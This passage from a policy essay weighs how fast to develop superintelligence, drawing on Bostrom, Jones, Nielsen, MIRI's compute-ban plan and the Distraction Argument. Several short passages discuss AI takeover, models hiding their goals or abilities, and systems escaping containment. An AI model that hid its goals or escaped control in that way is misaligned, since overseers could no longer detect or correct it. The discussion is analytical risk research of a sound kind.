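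The 97% comes from Bostrom's crudest model, which only compares launching now with never launching. When he allows for delay, the best wait is often a few years, because waiting makes the launch safer but people die in the meantime. If the step risk is 10% and falls by a tenth every year, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once, whereas under Binder's rule it was to wait 16 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about nine years. Bostrom also thinks that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

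The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, he writes as a 58-year-old who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it depends heavily on his choice to count only existing people. In a note to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question in terms of minimising existential risk but set this aside. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should be closer to the 2% in the table than to the 19%.

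Hurrying first and pausing later also depends on someone being able to pause. Bostrom himself notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a company that raced to AGI might have time to pause for only a few months. He doesn't present the paper as a policy recommendation.

### Whether growth makes people safer

Economists have asked the same question about technological progress in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress may raise the yearly risk for a while but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Another is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so existential risk might rise and then fall as countries get richer, as some kinds of pollution have done.

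Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will spend enough on safety to end the danger once their incomes have quadrupled. This takes 70 years if incomes grow by 2% a year and 35 years if they grow by 4%. With a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is 13% in the slower case and 7% in the faster one. But if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk, the total in the faster case is 13% again. Faster growth lowers the total risk here only if the yearly risk rises by a smaller proportion than the growth rate does.

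Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a later version, which argues that stopping progress is not safe if a risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against the view that standing still is safe, but a weaker one for speeding up AI in particular, because the 2024 result concerns all technologies accelerating equally. AI might advance dangerous research much faster than it makes people richer or helps them build defences.

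The model also assumes that people act on their greater desire for safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version objected that countries might keep building dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they became. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that richer societies "pivot to safety" but suggests that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth. People could shift effort from speeding up science to making it safer, without stopping science altogether.

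In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

Suppose a person's life at today's income is worth 6 units. On one assumption, every tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units, however rich people already are. On another, extra income matters less and less, and no amount of it can add more than 1 unit. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for more income.

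| Rise in income | Each tenfold rise adds 2.3 units | Income can add at most 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 10,000-fold | 61% | 14% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in its model. If the benefits of extra income diminish faster than in the middle column, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones finds that people should accept far more risk if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. The 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's paper are an extreme case of this.

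### Whether alignment work hastens the danger

Michael Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to prioritize alignment in the hope that a controlled superintelligence would protect people from every other danger. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it, and he fears that superintelligence would make terrorists more competent. Even if the leading companies aligned their own systems perfectly, armies, criminals and people who object to restrictions on principle could build others without safeguards. He expects this to be easier than building safe systems, because understanding the world is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about what an aligned system should refuse to do.

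Nielsen also thinks alignment work can make matters worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s to make AI safer. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the present race. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety", meaning safety work that companies will pay for because it makes their products sell. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

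In June 2025, Nielsen published a critique of his own essay. Some readers had taken him to mean that nobody should align AI. He replied that alignment is probably necessary but is not the goal itself. He compared safe AI to fire safety, which takes much more than safe matches. Fire protection cost the United States about $273 billion in 2014, by one estimate he cites, and fires still caused $55 billion in losses.

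Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the harder objection that if a single superintelligence ends up in charge of the world, its alignment determines what happens to everyone. Nielsen answered that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so an extra person can do more good elsewhere. He thinks alignment work has brought such a takeover closer in time but probably made it less likely, and he admits the issue is very complicated. He also considers a historical objection. Someone told in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected ruin, but laws and institutions improved. Nielsen accepts this but sees no guarantee that they will improve fast enough again.

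His point about product improvements is persuasive, but he seems too confident that companies will do enough of the alignment work that matters most. A company gains customers by making its chatbot polite, but it gains much less from finding out that its best model is hiding its goals, since that might delay a launch. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not clearly on track to align superintelligence suggests that there is still too little of this work.

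Alignment research can still do more good than harm despite its side effects. Suppose a research programme cuts the risk of losing control from 10% to 6%, but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8% by making AI more popular. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these outcomes falls from 14.5% to 13.5%. The programme would be harmful overall if it raised the risk of misuse above about 9%. Nielsen gives good reasons to expect the risk of misuse to rise, but nobody knows by how much.

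### What each measure protects against

Safety measures differ in how much they do about each danger, and some protect people from one by making another worse.

| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse by people | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Addresses it directly | Helps only if the system also refuses harmful requests and users can't undo this | Makes powerful AI more attractive to buy |
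| AI that answers questions but pursues no goals | Addresses it directly | Does little, since answers can teach people to make weapons | Companies that build agents may win the market |
| Defensive technology | Closes some routes to a takeover | Addresses it directly | Some defences also help attackers |
| Limits on access | Helps if they restrict what AI systems can reach | Helps if they restrict who can use the models | Concentrates power in those who keep access |
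| Pause or prohibition | Postpones it | Postpones new dangers but leaves existing models | Enforcement may require intrusive surveillance |

Nielsen doubts that companies would try to prevent power-seeking by building AI without goals, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with some independence. Users could also turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

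Limits on access to the most capable models create the sharpest conflict between the two dangers. Suppose only three companies were allowed to run those models. Terrorists would find the models much harder to use, and inspectors would have fewer companies to watch. But the people who ran those companies, or a government that seized them, might gain enough power to rule everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this concentration of power among the catastrophic risks of AGI that works exactly as its owners intend.

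Nielsen suggests that people choosing what to work on should ask whether their work would make AI companies more powerful or build capacity elsewhere in society. He favours better governance and defensive technology, as does the d/acc movement, which wants people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. This approach is useful whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Nielsen concedes that defenders will increasingly depend on AI, and so may strengthen the companies they hoped to counterbalance.

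### Calls to slow down or stop

Only a halt to more powerful AI could hold back both dangers at once. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition for a prohibition on superintelligence attracted tens of thousands of signatures but did not include a plan for how it would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI provide a detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's argument that extinction is the expected outcome appeared earlier.

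Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but the banned level only after four years. A secret project would therefore need many more chips, which would make it easier to find. The coalition would also ban some research on algorithms, since better algorithms could produce dangerous models with fewer calculations.

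Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, cost industry a great deal and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will to adopt it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

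They also argue that a halt would reduce misuse, so people who don't fear a takeover might support it too. That holds for future models, but the plan deliberately keeps today's AI available, and anyone who already has an open model could continue to use it. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the proposed limit. A halt would still give people time to build defences against what these models can do.

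In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that had published a prominent forecast of AI disaster the year before, made the less drastic proposal of delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. If the step risk were 10% today and fell by a tenth each year, a 14-year delay would bring it to about 2.3%, close to the level at which Binder's rule favours launching. If safety research went much more slowly, 2040 would be too early.

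Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military programmes or less cautious countries. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to support one later, and a temporary pause might become permanent. How likely these are depends on who pauses. A company that pauses by using up its lead over competitors needs no new surveillance, and its pause ends when they catch up. An international ban could last much longer, but it would need strong enforcement, which might lead to tyranny.

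The best time to pause also depends on which danger the pause is meant to reduce. Bostrom wants the pause to come late, because researchers learn most from a finished system. But models well short of superintelligence may already help people to make pathogens, and holding back superintelligence doesn't stop people from using copies of those models that are already public. Companies could partly address both dangers by studying their most capable systems internally for longer before releasing them. This would work only if they could keep the systems from escaping or being stolen, and the break-ins of July 2026 give little reason to assume that they can.

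### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think attention to extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view, which they call the Distraction Argument, from newspapers, blogs and interviews. According to the critics, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. As a result, they say, biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy go unaddressed.

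Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about existential risk caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT's release, and they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern. More investment could also fund work on both present and future problems. They add that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives.

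Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

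This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence that governments and research funders can act on several at once, because they have limited money and staff. If a regulator has ten inspectors and assigns eight to look for signs of an AI takeover, only two are left to investigate biased hiring software.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms. This argument depends on there being plenty of time before superintelligence arrives. The evidence for that in July 2025 was that AI progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. The research systems that Chan and colleagues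 described in September 2026 have made that evidence out of date. This weakens the case for postponing work on superintelligence, but not the case for dealing with present harms.

Some spending would help with both. If a company has to report serious failures and let outsiders test its models, those outsiders can look for bias as well as for signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Other spending forces a choice, because research on how to switch off a superintelligence will not help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.
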